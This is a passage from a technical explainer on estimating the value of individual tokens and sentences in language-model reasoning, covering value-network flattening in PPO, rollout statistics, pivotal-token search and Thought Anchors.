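Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, named the problem "value flattening". They measured values at 19 points within each of 64 responses from a 4-billion-parameter model, with 128 to 256 rollouts per point. The rollout values often changed sharply between neighbouring points, while the value network's estimates barely changed. This comparison, which was missing for game-playing agents, shows that the learned values in this case are clearly flatter than they should be. They also trained value networks on FrozenLake, a small grid game with holes to avoid. As they enlarged the grid without changing the training setup, the estimates became smoother and less accurate.

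They suggest two causes. With λ = 1 and a single reward R at the end, every position in a response has the same training target. The average squared error of the T estimates v₁, v₂, …, whose mean is v̄, then splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The second part is the variance of the estimates within the response, so the loss directly penalises variation.

This penalty can't flatten the estimates by itself, because exact values still have the lowest average loss over many responses. Suppose the value is 0.5 for the first half of every response and then jumps to 0 or 1 with equal probability. A network that outputs 0.5 throughout has a loss of 0.25. Exact values add a variance penalty of 0.0625 but reduce the first part of the loss from 0.25 to 0.0625, for a total of 0.125. Something else, such as too little data or training, must stop the network from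 learning the jump.

The other suggested cause is that neighbouring states share almost all their text. Li and colleagues found that training on nearby tokens changes the network's parameters in similar directions, and that this similarity declines as the tokens get further apart. Training on every token therefore produces many nearly redundant updates, which may push the value estimates of neighbouring states up or down together.

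To weaken both effects, they trained the value network only at the points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, with one more near the end of long responses. This reduced its squared error at the three main positions by 36%, 11% and 21%, and the language model's average maths score rose from 37.6% to 45.6%. Training at three random positions instead gave a score of only 36.6%. Random positions should also have reduced the variance penalty, and the closest two would be an eighth of a response apart on average, so redundant updates don't obviously explain the failure. The fixed positions may help for some other reason.

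Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested whether value networks at least get the direction of a change in the chance of success right. They ran 128 rollouts from each of nine points in a response and compared the changes between neighbouring points. During the training of an 8-billion-parameter model, the network's estimates moved in the same direction as the rollout results 50.3% of the time at first and 45.9% later, no better than chance. When the model wrongly wrote in one response that "the only solution is x=0", the chance of success fell by 0.992, but the network's estimate rose by 0.036.

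Some of these disagreements are unavoidable, because noise determines the measured direction when the true change is close to zero. But noise alone would make only about 32% of measured changes larger than one standard error, and in the PPO run, 60% to 68% of the nonzero changes were larger than that. In a separate test with a frozen language model, the standard network agreed with the rollouts on the direction of only 51% of the changes larger than one standard error.

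Wang and colleagues redesigned the network using Bayes' rule. Each token multiplies the odds of success by the probability that the model chooses that token in responses that will succeed, divided by the probability that it does so in responses that will fail. Their network outputs one number per token and adds these numbers to get the logarithm of the odds. In the frozen-model test, agreement on the larger changes rose to 54%, which is still poor. Average maths scores rose by 7.0 and 8.4 percentage points for two model sizes, so even slightly better value estimates may help training considerably.

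These teams made their comparisons with rollouts only on language models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results don't show how well the value networks of much larger models work.

### How precisely rollouts measure a jump

Suppose 40 of 100 rollouts succeed from just before a sentence, and 85 of 100 succeed from just after it. The estimated change is 0.45. If the two sets of rollouts are independent, its standard error is

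√(0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.85 × 0.15/100) ≈ 0.061

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.57, so the jump is almost certainly real, although its size is uncertain. With nine rollouts at each point, the standard error would be 0.20, and the same measured jump would be only a little more than twice the standard error. Estimates this noisy can still be useful in training, which averages over many responses, but they are unreliable for explaining a single response.

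Small changes take many more rollouts to detect. When the value is near 0.5, we need about 800 rollouts at each point for a change of 0.05 to be twice its standard error.

Testing every sentence in a response also produces false alarms. Suppose a response has 144 sentences, the chance of success stays at 0.5 throughout, and we run 100 rollouts at each point. The standard error of each measured change is then 0.071. If we label every sentence with a measured change of at least 0.2 as important, we will wrongly label about two sentences for every three responses.

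### Searching for pivotal tokens

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a Microsoft language model, applies the same idea to single tokens. Its example is a solution by OpenAI's GPT-4o to a maths problem that the model had a 31% chance of solving. The researchers ran 529 rollouts after each token to estimate the chance of success, so the standard error of a change is at most 0.031. They marked tokens that changed the chance by at least 0.2.

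At one point the model chose the token "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, and this made success likely. A later token with a probability of 0.12 put the solution at risk again. Many other tokens in the response had low probabilities but weren't pivotal, so an unlikely token isn't necessarily important.

The report's search method avoids measuring every token by first comparing the chance of success at the two ends of a passage. If the difference is below a threshold, it stops. Otherwise, it splits the passage and repeats the test on each part until only single tokens remain. If one token in a 4,000-token response accounts for the whole change and the method halves each passage, it needs measurements at only about 14 points. Like StateMask, it can miss choices whose effects cancel. For example, if one token raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8 and a later one lowers it back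 to 0.4, the search stops immediately.

The Phi-4 team used the search to create training data. Each example contains the text before a pivotal token, a next token that raises the chance of success, and another that lowers it. They used only questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy or very hard questions.

Pivotal tokens are often valid choices. In one example, the model could solve an equation by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn. Both are valid, but this model was more likely to reach the right answer by cross-multiplying. The search measures which choices matter for a particular model, and another model might do equally well with either method.

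### Progress for a different model

A different model from the one that wrote the response can complete the rollouts. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) propose rewarding each step for its progress, which they define as the change in the chance of a correct answer. They argue for measuring this chance with a separate policy, the "prover".

The choice of prover changes which steps look important. A prover that succeeds from any starting text would show no progress at any step, and neither would one that always fails. A useful prover must succeed more often after good steps than after bad ones. Setlur and colleagues trained networks to predict progress and used them to guide a search for solutions. The search was more than 8% more accurate than one guided by models that score only final outcomes, and it used computation 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently.

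Another reason to use a different policy is speed. *ProAct* (2026), which trains language models to act in interactive environments, reports that a 4-billion-parameter model took three to six seconds to reason about and choose a single action. Its method therefore estimates values by playing random actions, which in the number puzzle 2048 allows more than 1,000 rollouts in under three seconds. But these values measure how well a random player would do. A position that is dangerous for a random player may be easy for the language model, so a change in these values may not match a change in the model's own chance of success.

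### Sentences the model would write anyway

Rollouts from just before a sentence often reproduce that sentence or one with the same meaning. Let q be the probability that this happens. As with the decision at the pit, the change in value is 1 − q times the difference between the value with the sentence and the value with a different one. In the example where the value rises from 0.40 to 0.85, suppose q is 0.25. The value with a different sentence must then be 0.25, so the sentence raises the chance of success by 0.60 compared with its alternatives. If q were 0.95 instead, the value beforehand would be 0.82 and the measured change only 0.03, although the sentence would still raise the chance of success by 0.60 compared with its alternatives.

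Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, corrected for this by discarding rollouts in which the replacement sentence was too similar in meaning to the original. They compared meanings by using a second network to convert the sentences to lists of numbers. They then measured how much the distribution of final answers differed between rollouts with the original sentence and rollouts with a dissimilar one. This measure also detects a change from one wrong answer to another, which doesn't affect the chance of success.

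Researchers studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten hard maths problems, each of which it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem, they analysed one correct and one incorrect response and ran 100 rollouts at each sentence. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt about earlier work or went back to correct it affected the final answer more than sentences containing calculations or recalled facts.

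An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately, gave a different result. Calculations had the largest effects, because they bring the model closer to the answer. But once the model has chosen a plan, it may be almost certain to do those calculations.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It first reasoned that five base-16 digits at four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the first digit needs only three bits. In its 13th sentence, it decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. In rollouts, accuracy rose sharply at that sentence. Forcing the model to answer right after that sentence didn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

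Discarding similar sentences works less well the more consistent the model is. If it writes an equivalent sentence 95% of the time, only about five of 100 rollouts contain an alternative. If those alternatives succeed a quarter of the time, the standard error of their success rate is 0.19. To keep 100 usable rollouts, we would have to run about 2,000. If the model always writes the same sentence, we have to supply a different one, and the result depends on which sentence we choose.

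### Tokens, sentences or longer steps

The responses in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Suppose we run 100 rollouts at each point and each rollout generates, on average, half a response. Kazemnejad and colleagues give a top speed of about 5,000 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. At that speed, analysing one response would take:

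| Points measured | Rollouts | Tokens generated | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 420,800 | 885 million | 49 hours |
| Every sentence | 14,400 | 30 million | 1.7 hours |
| Nine fixed points | 900 | 1.9 million | 6 minutes |

Estimating value at fixed points takes little enough compute for large comparisons, though Wang and colleagues still needed 5.9 million rollouts to test two methods at five stages of training. The change in value between two points is the sum of all the token advantages in between, so a good choice and a bad one can cancel out. Fixed points may also fall in the middle of a sentence, which makes it harder to tell what the model did to cause a change.

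Measuring value at each token locates changes most precisely, but the token where the value jumps may not contain the idea that matters. If a model usually finds its mistake after writing "Wait", the chance of success rises at that word, before the model has corrected anything. The tokens that make the correction may then barely change the value, because the model was already likely to write them. Measuring the change in value over a whole sentence or step groups these tokens together. Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences because they are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several reasoning steps.

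Interchangeable steps are a problem for any choice of unit, as they were in the paddle example. If a model checks for an error twice, replacing either check alone hardly changes its chance of success. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully handle such cases. To detect their joint effect, researchers would have to replace both checks in the same rollout, and a response with 144 sentences has 10,296 possible pairs of sentences.
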